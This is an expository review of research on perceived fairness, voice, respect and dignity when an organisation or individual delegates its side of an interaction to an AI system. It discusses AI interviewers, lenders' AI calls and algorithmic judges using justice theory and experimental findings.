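# Perceived fairness and dignity when one side of an interaction delegates to AI

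## One-sided delegation and the psychology of fair treatment

In one-sided delegation, an AI system carries out one party's part in an interaction while the other party takes part in person. The delegator is the person or organisation that hands over its part, the AI delegate is the system that speaks, decides or bargains for the delegator, and the counterpart is the person who has to deal with the delegate. An employer whose AI interviews job applicants is a delegator, and so is a customer whose phone assistant rings a restaurant to book a table. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how people react to the way others treat them and make decisions about them, and most of the terms for judging such encounters come from this work on justice. Moral philosophers also ask whether the arrangement wrongs the counterpart, which it might do even if the counterpart has no complaint.

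Individuals, not only institutions, can now delegate phone calls to AI. In September 2026, Google let Pixel 11 owners test a feature that has its assistant, Gemini, call businesses for them, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). In November, Meta's assistant Muse began calling US businesses for paying subscribers, according to Loosemore's *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (2026). Also in November, Google began to offer its calling feature free in six countries, including the United States, Japan and India, according to *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (2026) by Rosenberg, a consultant who sells AI receptionists to small firms. When a shop's AI receptionist answers a call from a customer's AI assistant, both sides have delegated.

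### What the delegator hands over

A delegator may hand over a decision, a conversation, a negotiation, or only the wording of a message.

Experiments on delegated decisions usually put money at stake. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five economic games in which ChatGPT could make one player's choices. In one, the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. When ChatGPT made the offer, a human participant still received the proposer's share. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which draws on the same game, suggests that people object when a machine divides money on someone's behalf, but not when it checks whether others have divided it fairly.

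A delegated conversation may involve hardly any decisions. An assistant that books a table follows its user's instructions, and the main difference for the restaurant's employee is that they aren't talking to the customer. In bargaining, the delegate both talks and makes concessions. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes delegation from assistance by comparing AI delegates in a negotiation with AI advisors and coaches. Someone who takes advice still makes each move, whereas someone who delegates cedes control. An AI delegate also differs from an AI that acts for itself. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) told some participants that the AI players in a bargaining game acted independently and told others that the AI players acted on behalf of a human, although every player was in fact a person. Only the second description fits one-sided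 delegation, because the person an AI delegate represents always gains or loses by what it does.

The wording of a message is the least a sender can delegate, since the sender still decides to write and presses send. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read messages such as a short apology from someone whose suggestions had led to criticism of an event plan. When a message carried a note that AI had helped write parts of it, participants treated it as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

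Any of these forms can be transparent, meaning the counterpart learns of the delegation, or opaque, meaning the counterpart cannot detect it. Dvorak and colleagues included both in their games. Under transparent delegation, each counterpart made two choices, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. Under opaque delegation, each counterpart made a single choice without knowing whether the partner would be a human or ChatGPT.

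### Three directions and four cases

Delegation may run from an institution towards an individual, from an individual towards an institution, or between equals. Four cases cover these directions.

When an employer's AI interviews an applicant, it asks the questions, scores the answers and decides who goes on to meet a manager, so the employer has delegated both a conversation and much of the hiring decision. When a lender's AI phones a borrower who has missed a payment, it tries to agree a repayment plan. This is also an institution delegating its side of an interaction with an individual, but the borrower already has a contract with the lender and owes it money, and the call is partly a negotiation.

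In the third case, a customer's AI phones a small shop to ask about stock and reserve an item. The customer is an individual dealing with an institution, but the institution may be one person at a counter with a queue waiting, while the customer is using a large technology company's product. A disabled customer may also rely on the AI to make the call. Loosemore raises the possibility that in Britain such a call could count as a reasonable adjustment, the kind of change that equality law requires service providers to make for disabled people.

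The last case is an AI-written apology from a friend. The two people are equals, nobody decides anything, and no money changes hands. The apology's value to the recipient depends on what it conveys about the friend.

### Four dimensions of justice

Researchers divide fair treatment into four dimensions. The first they added was distributive justice, the fairness of an outcome. In J. Stacy Adams's 1965 equity theory, people compare what they put into and get out of a relationship with what others put in and get out. For example, an applicant who prepared for weeks will feel the comparison keenly if the job goes to someone who did not.

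Procedural justice is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker opened the subject in 1975 by showing that procedures affect how people react to an outcome and to whoever is responsible for it. They distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before the decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. Gerald Leventhal widened the idea in 1980 with a list of rules, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld summarise in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996). Under these rules, a fair procedure is consistent, free of self-interest and based on accurate information. It also allows for correction, represents everyone concerned and meets ethical standards. An AI interviewer could plausibly be more consistent than a tired manager, but worse at allowing correction if the applicant has nobody to tell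 that the system misheard an answer.

In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added interactional justice, the fairness of how a person is treated during a process, to the existing concepts of distributive and procedural justice. Jason Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire separately measured its two parts, interpersonal justice, which concerns respect, and informational justice, which concerns honest and adequate explanation. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, found moderate to high correlations among the four dimensions, but also found that each helps predict how fairly people think they were treated after accounting for the others.

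Respondents to Colquitt's questionnaire rate how far their experience met each standard, from 1 (a small extent) to 5 (a large extent). The score for each dimension is the average of its items. The questions for the late borrower would be roughly as follows.

| Dimension | What typical items ask | The same question about the lender's call |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Does the outcome reflect what you put in? | Is the repayment plan reasonable, given what you have paid so far? |
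| Procedural | Could you express your views? Was the procedure consistent and unbiased? | Could you explain the missed payment before the AI fixed the terms? |
| Interpersonal | Did he or she treat you politely and with dignity? | Did the caller speak to you with respect? |
| Informational | Did he or she explain things candidly and thoroughly? | Did the caller explain the charges truthfully and in full? |

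The items on respect refer to a "he or she", meaning the person who carried out the procedure. When an AI makes the call for a lender, the borrower could take this to mean either the AI or the lender. The borrower might find the AI polite and still think that the lender showed little respect by not calling in person. A second problem, which predates AI but also applies here, is that the standard scales measure how far others followed the rules of justice, not how far they broke them (Colquitt et al., 2015). A low score for respect could therefore come from an indifferent call or an insulting one.

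### From a story to a fairness score

Much of the evidence on AI comes from vignette experiments, in which participants judge written scenarios that differ only in the feature under test. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) is an unusually complete example. Its participants read about John Smith, who seeks a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and is always refused. Either a human or an algorithm decides, and both are described as highly accurate. The stories also vary in whether John gets a hearing and whether anyone can follow the reasoning, which makes 24 versions. Each participant read one and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

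The human-AI fairness gap is the difference in rated fairness between the same procedure run by a human and by an AI. Because participants were randomly assigned to stories, the gap can be measured by subtracting the average rating of the algorithmic versions from that of the human versions. It was 0.466 points among 1,710 Americans in September 2020 and 0.578 points in a second experiment in March 2021, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story.

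The ratings are informative only when compared within a story. According to the article's regression estimates, the human judge in the bail story scored about 4.6 and the algorithm about 4.2, while the human arbitrator in the camera dispute scored only 3.6. An algorithm that kept a man in jail was thus rated fairer than a human who refused him a refund, presumably because participants brought different expectations to the two settings. Even comparisons within a story reflect only what onlookers with nothing to lose thought about John.

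The AI in those experiments was imaginary, described as using "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques", and the data were collected before the public was familiar with chatbots. The gap has persisted since then, at least for judges. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated decisions attributed to AI judges as less procedurally and interactionally fair, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as purely human ones.

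### The fair process effect

In Sutton's interview *Fairness brings together psychological processes that matter in society* (2024), the Utrecht psychologist Kees van den Bos describes the fair process effect as people's positive response to genuinely fair treatment. He says people become more trusting and cooperative when they can speak and a competent authority listens to them with respect. They also accept a bad outcome more readily after a fair procedure. Theories differ on why, but van den Bos thinks fair treatment signals to people that their group values them.

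Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the fairness of a procedure affected people's reactions much more when the outcome was bad than when they got what they wanted. In one of the experiments they describe, Jerald Greenberg gave participants a clerical task and paid some of them less than their performance deserved. He also varied how sound his method of measuring performance was and how considerately the experimenter behaved, then recorded how much money participants stole. They stole most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not average the results of the 45 samples, because the studies measured reactions as different as theft and loyalty to an employer, so their review is stronger evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

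If the pattern carries over to AI delegates, people who come away with nothing, such as rejected applicants or borrowers whose plan the lender refuses, will be the most sensitive to being handed to one, while a shopkeeper who makes a sale may not care whether a person or an AI called.

A Dutch government project called Fair Tracks has put the effect to practical use by having officials phone citizens who have complained about or objected to a decision and talk the problem through. Sutton, citing van den Bos, reports that citizens who felt the procedure was fair were also more satisfied with the result and trusted the government more. This is a correlation, and some of them may have judged the call favorably because it went their way. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) avoided this problem by assigning the procedure in an experiment. Participants who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges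 more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling.

In the same experiment, the effect of fair procedure on trust was not statistically significant among participants who put their result down largely to external causes. The effect of fair procedure also depends on prior trust. Across three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found that people who trusted an authority reacted especially badly when outcome and procedure were both poor, whereas people who distrusted it reacted especially well when both were good. A fair procedure therefore does little to soften a refusal for people who distrust the authority. If borrowers already distrust a lender's AI, a courteous script could help the lender less than it hopes.

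### Perceived and actual fairness

All these measurements concern perceived fairness, or how fair the counterpart or an onlooker believes the interaction to be. Brockner and Wiesenfeld state in a footnote that they study people's perceptions of justice, not an objective definition of it. Actual fairness depends on whether the outcome, procedure and treatment meet the standards they ought to meet, whatever anyone believes.

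Computer scientists have defined part of actual fairness mathematically. One criterion, demographic parity, requires an AI interviewer to pass the same share of applicants from each social group. An auditor can check this without asking applicants how the interview felt. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that such criteria leave out much of what people mean by fairness, including respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. These omissions matter as much for actual fairness as for perceived fairness. An interviewer that satisfies demographic parity but gives false reasons for its rejections treats applicants unfairly, even if they never find out.

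Perceived fairness matters because people act on it. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people to stop trusting and accepting a system they see as unjust, even if it passes every technical test. For example, borrowers may stop answering a lender's calls.

However, perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether the treatment deserves acceptance, because small changes can shift it. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two further experiments with 7,651 participants and added a version in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. This closed the fairness gap even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation, although only partly among Black liberal participants. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed algorithm.

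Van den Bos is more optimistic. He told Sutton that people are very good at distinguishing sincere fair treatment from imitations, which protects the effect against abuse. Both may be right about their own settings, since a citizen talking with an official can pick up much that a written vignette leaves out. The applicant and the borrower are more like the vignette's reader, because they see little of how the AI delegate works or who, if anyone, checks it, and have to rely largely on what the delegator tells them.

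Fairness ratings are even less informative when people don't know they are dealing with an AI. A borrower who mistakes the lender's AI for a considerate employee may rate the call highly on all four dimensions of fairness. We cannot determine from those ratings whether the lender owed the borrower the truth, or whether a person can be wronged without minding, as some accounts of dignity hold.

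## Voice: whether being heard by an AI counts as being heard

Voice is the chance to put one's case to whoever decides, before they decide. A rejected applicant may have spent half an hour answering an AI interviewer's questions, and a borrower may have told a lender's AI at length why a payment was late. Whether speaking to the AI gave them a voice depends on why people want one, which psychologists have explained in two main ways.

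### Two reasons to want a say

Thibaut and Walker argue that people want to present evidence because it may get them a better result. Someone who cannot make the decision can still influence whoever does, and on this instrumental view, a hearing is worth as much as the influence it gives.

In 1988, E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people treat the way an authority deals with them as a sign of their standing in the group. An authority that listens shows the speaker that they are a member whose view matters, so a hearing has value even for someone who loses.

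Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two answers against each other in 1990. They gave students a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the goal, some could comment only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, as the instrumental answer predicts. But those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than did those who never spoke. Influence cannot explain that difference, so people seem to value voice for both reasons.

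However, speaking up does not always help when it comes late or cannot affect the outcome. In their review of this research, Chen and colleagues note that people must also feel heard and see their participation as meaningful, not a sham. They cite a 2002 study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones, in which speaking up lowered fairness ratings when people saw little chance of having an effect. It also matters who is listening. The two laboratory studies in *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found that people's wish to speak varied with the characteristics of the authority that would hear their grievance.

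Cropanzano et al. (2001) add a third model of why people care about justice, the moral virtues model, in which people value fairness as a moral principle, apart from what they gain or their standing with others.

### What each explanation predicts for an AI listener

On the instrumental explanation, voice depends on whether speaking can change the result, not on whether the listener is a person or an AI. If a borrower mentions a hospital stay and the lender's AI then offers a longer repayment period, the borrower has had as much voice as an employee with the same discretion would have given. The borrower has had no voice if the AI records the story and offers the only plan its settings allow, and the same would be true with an employee reading from a fixed script. The explanation also implies that people should value a hearing more when the decision-maker makes more mistakes, because there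 are more mistakes to correct.

The relational explanation is harder to apply because an AI is not a member of the borrower's community and has no esteem to offer. A strict reading implies that speaking to an AI should make a procedure seem fairer only by giving the borrower influence over the decision, and that speaking after the decision should have no effect. But the borrower may judge the lender by its choice of procedure. They could take any hearing as a sign that the lender thinks customers deserve one, or the absence of an employee as a sign that it does not think customers are worth an employee's time.

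People may also respond to the AI as they would to a person. Chen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people applied social rules to computers even though they knew the rules made no sense there. For example, they rated a computer more gently when that same computer asked for the rating. An attentive AI could therefore make someone feel heard even though nobody had listened.

Repeating the 1990 experiment with an AI listener would help separate these explanations. If people felt more fairly treated after speaking to an AI that could no longer change anything, influence could not be the reason. The experiments below instead varied whether a hearing took place, how often the system made mistakes or what reasons it gave, which separates the explanations less clearly.

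### Leventhal's criteria applied to an AI delegate

A fair procedure needs more than voice. An AI delegate does well on some of Leventhal's six criteria and badly on others.

An AI interviewer's clearest advantage is consistency, but scoring every applicant by the same rule does not guarantee that it treats similar applicants alike. If its speech recognition makes more errors with some accents, two applicants who give equally good answers can get different scores.

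The comparison is closer on bias suppression. An AI has no friends to favour and no career to protect, but it may have learned from past decisions that favoured some groups. A lender's AI also acts for the lender, as did the employee it replaces, so neither is a neutral judge. The AI's bias is easier to detect, though, because an auditor can quickly test software by presenting the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed. Chen and colleagues, quoting the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, point out that nobody can reliably test a human judge this way.

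Accuracy depends on the task. An AI can take in a borrower's whole payment history, but it may miss that one late payment coincided with a funeral. A typical AI delegate probably does worst on correctability, which depends on what the delegator builds. An employee who mishears a figure can correct it during the call and can ask a manager about a case the rules don't cover. An AI can recalculate in seconds, but only if it recognises the correction or the borrower can reach someone who will enter it.

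Representativeness requires a procedure to reflect the concerns of the people it affects, mainly by giving them a voice. AI can give more people that chance, since an employer that could interview ten applicants in person can let hundreds speak to software. But what they say counts only if the scoring can take it into account. The last criterion, ethicality, rules out methods such as deception or invasion of privacy, and the delegator mostly determines whether an AI delegate meets it. Constantly recording and analyzing a person's voice may raise objections that a conversation with an employee would not.

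### A hearing before a robot judge

The experiments with John Smith's camera, bail and manslaughter cases are the most direct test of whether a hearing before an AI has any value. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Some stories presented the reasoning as a flowchart that people could follow, while the others described it as too complex to explain in simple terms. The table compares the average effects of a hearing and of understandable reasoning, as Chen and colleagues measured them, with the fairness gap.

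| Change in the story | September 2020, three stories | March 2021, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

None of these effects differed detectably between the three stories in the first experiment. One might have expected people to insist on a human much more for the sentencing decision, which involved John's character and up to ten extra years in prison, than for the camera dispute, which depended on whether there was a smudge on a lens.

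The regression estimates compare the value of a hearing before a person with one before an algorithm, which the averages combine. In the first experiment, a hearing added about 0.47 points when a human decided and 0.13 when an algorithm did, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the second, which was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, a hearing added 0.36 points with a human judge and 0.23 with an algorithm, and the difference was again not significant.

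Chen and colleagues conclude that people do not regard a hearing before an AI as meaningless, and their second experiment supports this. But it does not show that a hearing before an AI is worth as much as one before a human. The results of both experiments favoured the human, and the margin of error in the second is wide enough that a hearing before an AI could be worth much less.

To find out why the algorithm scored lower, they also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief explains. If people rated algorithms as less fair only because they thought them less accurate, participants who rated the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would also rate them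 equally fair. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the fairness gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John accounted for 12.0%, and beliefs about voice for 2.0%.

This suggests that the gap is mostly about competence. The stories described both decision-makers as highly accurate, but participants apparently believed this less about the algorithm. If so, the gap could narrow or even reverse as people see algorithms perform well.

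The percentages warrant caution. The study randomly assigned participants to read about a judge or an algorithm, but it could not assign their beliefs about either, and someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it lower on both accuracy and fairness. The analysis adjusted for trust in legal authorities but could not rule this out. The small share for voice means that replacing a judge with an algorithm lowered fairness ratings mostly for other reasons. Voice still matters to fairness, since the hearing raised ratings. Participants were also guessing how John felt, and a defendant who had just spoken to a computer for twenty minutes might have answered differently.

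### Do applicants value procedure only for correcting errors?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, put people closer to the position of the counterpart. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times which of two hiring systems they would rather face. In this conjoint experiment, the systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature added to the chance that people chose a system. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether a human made the decision, whether there was an independent audit for bias, and whether applicants got an explanation, could ask for a human evaluation from the start, or could have a human review a rejection.

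A human decision-maker raised the chance that people would choose a system by 27 percentage points on average, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Human review after a rejection added 16 points. An explanation added 13, as did the option of a human from the start, and the audit added 7.

If the instrumental explanation is right and a review is worth only the mistakes it might reverse, people should value a review more as the system gets worse. A system that rejects 30% of qualified applicants makes three times as many of those mistakes as one that rejects 10%, so on the simplest version of the explanation a review should be worth about three times as much. Since the average value was 16 points, that would mean a rise from roughly 8 to 23. Wang and colleagues found that the value of a review changed by less than 3 points across the whole range, and that the values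 of the audit and the option of a human from the start were also steady.

The results for human involvement were even less consistent with applicants wanting it as protection against mistakes. Its advantage was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. Applicants also slightly preferred a human who decides with the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has passed. Only the first could choose someone the AI would have rejected, but this preference did not grow as the AI made more mistakes.

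These results count against a purely instrumental explanation, but they don't establish the relational one. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so there were always errors to correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that applicants may also doubt that reviews work well at an employer whose system fails so often, which would cancel out the greater need for reviews. Concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern. The choices were also hypothetical, and the features involved none of the delay or effort of a real appeal.

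The experiment also provides little evidence about being heard by an AI, because the review and the alternative evaluation both led to a human. It shows that applicants want a way to reach a person even when the software rarely errs. Chen's participants, who never had to face the algorithm themselves, gave some credit for a hearing that involved no person.

### Reduced to numbers, or judged without favour

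People want a listener to pay attention to the particulars of their case. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, found that people saw personnel decisions by algorithms as less fair than identical decisions by humans, and traced this to a belief that algorithms are reductionist. People believed that algorithms turn a person's qualities into numbers (quantification) and ignore the circumstances behind them (decontextualisation). An applicant who left work for two years to care for a parent might fear that an algorithm will record the absence only as a 24-month gap. The evidence came from four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation.

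This helps explain why thoroughness mattered so much in the robot-court experiments. People who think an algorithm leaves out part of their story have reason to doubt its accuracy as well as whether it treats them respectfully. But Newman's experiments predate conversational AI and tested algorithms that evaluated employee data. An applicant can tell a modern AI interviewer about the sick parent in their own words, and it can ask a follow-up question. The complaint about being reduced to numbers might then weaken, unless the applicant suspects that the conversation will be turned into a score anyway.

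Other people fear instead that a human will pay too much attention to who they are. In the first study in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), 118 participants imagined applying to two companies, one where an experienced manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the human would be more impartial) to +10 (the AI would be more impartial), the average answer was 4.2. Yet 76.7% preferred the human. They also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

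That remark is about voice in the instrumental sense. People can influence a listener they can charm, but that listener is also less impartial towards everyone else. If people prefer humans for this reason, they should change their minds when they expect the human to be against them. In a second study with 369 participants, 63% chose a human with a known bias in their favour, but only 19% chose one with a known bias against them. When they knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI.

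A third study, by the same team, used a milder threat. Participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. Among those with low status, 41.4% chose an AI interviewer over a human, compared with 19.3% of those with high status. Claudy and colleagues thus found that expecting prejudice makes an AI more attractive, but most people who expected to be looked down on still chose a human. Self-interest explains part of the preference for a human listener, but much of it remains unexplained. Applicants whom an employer's managers have tended to overlook may also welcome its decision to delegate interviews to AI, while those who interview well may dislike it.

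### When the outcome matters more than the procedure

Sometimes people don't seem to mind who decides. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in 39 courses at a German university, where 329 students entered their preferred topics for presentations or projects in an online tool. Some lecturers said they would allocate the topics themselves, and others said an AI would. In fact, the same conventional matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. Perceived fairness was almost the same in both groups, at around 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5, and so were ratings of respect. The statistical analysis favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about five to one. Students who thought their own topic was more favourable tended to give higher ratings.

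The lack of a gap makes sense here. The form asked every student what they wanted, so all had the same voice, and allocating topics by stated preference involves little context that a machine could miss. The stakes were also low. The link between favourable outcomes and perceived fairness is a correlation, and students who thought the process fair may have viewed their topic more favourably as a result.

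*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 929 participants in Germany that assigned good and bad outcomes at random. Participants told an AI their preferences about matters such as work tasks, garden plots and kindergarten places. They then received no explanation of how it decided, a short summary of the factors it considered, or a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. Those who got what they had asked for rated both the outcome and the procedure as much fairer. The explanations made no difference, even to people who got a bad result, although the fair process effect suggests they should matter most to that group.

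This does not show that procedure is irrelevant to people who deal with AI. Everyone in the experiment had voice, since they all stated their preferences first, and the experiment had no human decision-maker for comparison. The explanations also described only how the system worked in general, and did not tell a parent why her child had not got the place.

### How much of the gap a better procedure can close

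Reasons that address the individual case can narrow the gap between how people rate automated and human decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters refusing a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a place on a master's course. Either an official had signed the letter or it stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letter gave no reasons, or only general ones, automated decisions scored at least 0.47 points lower than officials' decisions on a seven-point scale. When it explained which facts of the applicant's case had led to the refusal, or what would have changed it, the difference fell to about 0.2. The difference was no longer detectable for the refugee or the student, but it remained for the daycare place.

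The official's letter gave the same reasons, so the gap narrowed because the reasons helped the automated decision more. Readers probably assume that an official has looked at the file but need evidence that a machine has. Such evidence would also answer the worry about decontextualisation. When a lender's AI declines a plan, referring to the borrower's hospital stay should make the decision seem fairer than citing the lender's policy would, and the difference should be larger than it would be for an employee using the same words.

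In the bail experiment by Chen and colleagues, the algorithm scored 0.52 points below the judge when neither held a hearing. Giving a hearing only to defendants who faced the algorithm reduced the gap to 0.29. With a hearing and reasoning that people could follow, the algorithm scored about as well as a judge who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call algorithmic offsetting. But when both the judge and the algorithm held a hearing, the gap was about 0.65, no smaller than when neither did.

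Offsetting therefore depends on what the AI replaces. An employer that used to reject most applications unread could plausibly match or improve on that by letting every applicant speak to an AI and telling those it rejects why. An employer that used to interview everyone in person could not expect the same, because its applicants already had a hearing and would lose the human interviewer.

The job seekers' choices suggest a similar limit. In that experiment, an explanation and a bias audit were features that did not require a human to hear the applicant. Together they added about 20 percentage points to a system's appeal, compared with 27 for a human decision-maker. The sum is rough because it assumes that people value each feature independently. Adding human review would more than make up the difference, but it would also mean that a person hears the applicant.

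The experiments suggest that better procedure can close about half of the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions when a human would offer the same procedure, provided that the reasons given are specific to the person. It can close nearly all of the gap when the human alternative is a bare refusal. But people can rate a decision as fairer for poor reasons. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, even a sentence saying that the decision followed the "applicable regulations" made it seem fairer. Chen and colleagues warn of long hearings that do nothing to change the outcome, and of soothing explanations that are untrue. A lender could let borrowers talk to its AI for as long as they like and still offer everyone the same plan. Many would probably rate the call as fairer than a letter, at least until they learned that everyone got the same offer.

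## Respectful treatment: attention, effort and sincerity

A rejected applicant might complain that an AI interviewer was biased, or that it did not treat them as a person. An employer can answer the complaint about bias by showing that the software gives similar applicants similar scores, but that evidence would not satisfy someone who objects to being judged by software at all. Colquitt's questionnaire covers bias under procedural justice and disrespect under interpersonal justice, so researchers can measure whether AI does worse on one than on the other.

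### Unbiased but disrespectful

*What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies in which American participants rated an evaluation by an AI or by a human from 1 to 5, using items based on Colquitt's. The table gives the average ratings.

| Participants | Respect: AI | Respect: human | Freedom from bias: AI | Freedom from bias: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
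| 197 people recalling an AI interview or a human one on Zoom | 3.91 | 4.61 | 3.88 | 4.39 |
| 195 people whose job interview had involved both | 3.80 | 4.30 | 3.68 | 3.96 |
| 403 readers of a story about a bank's performance review | 2.59 | 3.53 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| 198 readers of a story about an insurer's performance review | 3.04 | 3.49 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

In their first study, Chun and colleagues compared real AI and human interviews from the previous year. They used Zoom interviews for the human group so that handshakes and other effects of meeting in person would not explain the difference. They also adjusted for interview length, salary and whether the person got an offer. But people who face an AI interviewer may apply to different employers from those who don't, so the second study used people whose interview had involved both an AI and a human evaluator. Each person described and rated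 only one of the two, picked at random. The gap in respect was smaller than in the first study, but it was still there.

In both studies, people who considered their evaluations equally unbiased still felt less respected by the AI. But among people who felt equally respected, the AI no longer seemed more biased than the human. In the story about the bank, after adjusting for respect, the algorithm even seemed less biased than the manager. Across the four studies, using an AI lowered perceived respect by an average of about 0.75 standard deviations and perceived freedom from bias by about 0.35.

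Half the readers of the bank story imagined receiving the review themselves, and half imagined an employee called Jason receiving it. The gap in respect was about the same in both groups, which gives some reassurance about vignette experiments that ask onlookers to judge how someone else was treated. However, both groups only imagined the review, so the comparison cannot show how someone who actually received it would feel.

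Chun and colleagues explain the pattern by individualised consideration, meaning attention to a person's own characteristics. People tend to believe that an algorithm applies one rule to everybody. Someone who believes this may not suspect discrimination, because they have little reason to feel singled out, but they may well feel overlooked. In the insurer story, participants rated the AI 2.74 for individualised consideration and a senior vice-president 3.23. The AI also scored 0.45 points lower on respect, and the difference in individualised consideration statistically accounted for about 0.32 of those points. Newman and colleagues linked a similar belief about algorithms to perceived unfairness in general.

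The complaints about disrespect and bias overlap more than these results suggest. In the insurer story, ratings of respect and of freedom from bias had a correlation of 0.81, so people who made one complaint usually made the other. The bias items were also less reliable than the respect items in all four studies, and random error in a measure makes any gap on it look smaller. Individualised consideration correlated as strongly with freedom from bias as with respect, so a lack of attention may well contribute to both complaints. Still, the studies do establish that persuading applicants that an employer's AI is impartial does not by itself persuade them that the employer respects them.

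### Good news from a machine, bad news from a person

How respectfully people feel they were treated also depends on the outcome they got. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, asked 446 North American workers to imagine decisions about hiring, training, bonuses, work assignments, promotion and dismissal. Either a manager or "an AI algorithm" analysed the same data and decided for or against them. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, used a similar design with 478 participants. In these scenarios, a healthcare professional or an AI app either looked for an illness (an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer) or decided who should get a kidney or a ventilator. The researchers counted a diagnosis as the good outcome because it explained the patient's symptoms.

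Both teams measured respectful treatment with items from Colquitt's questionnaire, and dehumanisation with items such as whether the decision-maker "is treating me as if I were an object". All averages below are out of 5, and a high dehumanisation score is bad.

| Measure and setting | Human, good outcome | AI, good outcome | Human, bad outcome | AI, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect: personnel | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
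| Respect: diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Respect: kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Dehumanisation: personnel | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Dehumanisation: diagnosis | 2.50 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Dehumanisation: kidney or ventilator | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

In personnel decisions and the allocation of scarce equipment, how respected people felt depended more on the outcome than on who decided. Workers felt more respected by an AI that gave them what they wanted than by a manager who refused it. In diagnosis, who decided mattered more, perhaps because finding an illness is both good and bad news and because patients expect to be examined by someone who cares about them.

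Dehumanisation followed a different pattern. In all three settings, participants felt more like objects when an AI gave them the good outcome than when a human gave them the bad one. A borrower could therefore be pleased with the plan a lender's AI agreed to and rate the call as respectful, yet still feel like an object, which the lender would miss if it asked customers only about respect.

In the personnel stories, people minded an AI more when the news was good, although the fair process effect suggests they should mind it most when the news is bad. A manager who said yes scored 0.59 points higher for respect than an AI that said yes, whereas refusals by the two did not differ significantly. People may value a manager's approval as praise, in addition to any practical benefit. In the medical stories, however, the gap was slightly larger for bad outcomes, so delegating only good news to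 AI would be no safer than delegating only bad news.

Participants' comments show how much the outcome affected their view of the process. "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result," said a patient in Formosa's study. Bankins and colleagues counted the points people made in their comments about decisions that were all based on the same data. Praise for using relevant data made up 26.3% of the points after good outcomes but 13.2% after bad ones, while complaints that the data were irrelevant or incomplete rose from 5.1% to 12.2%.

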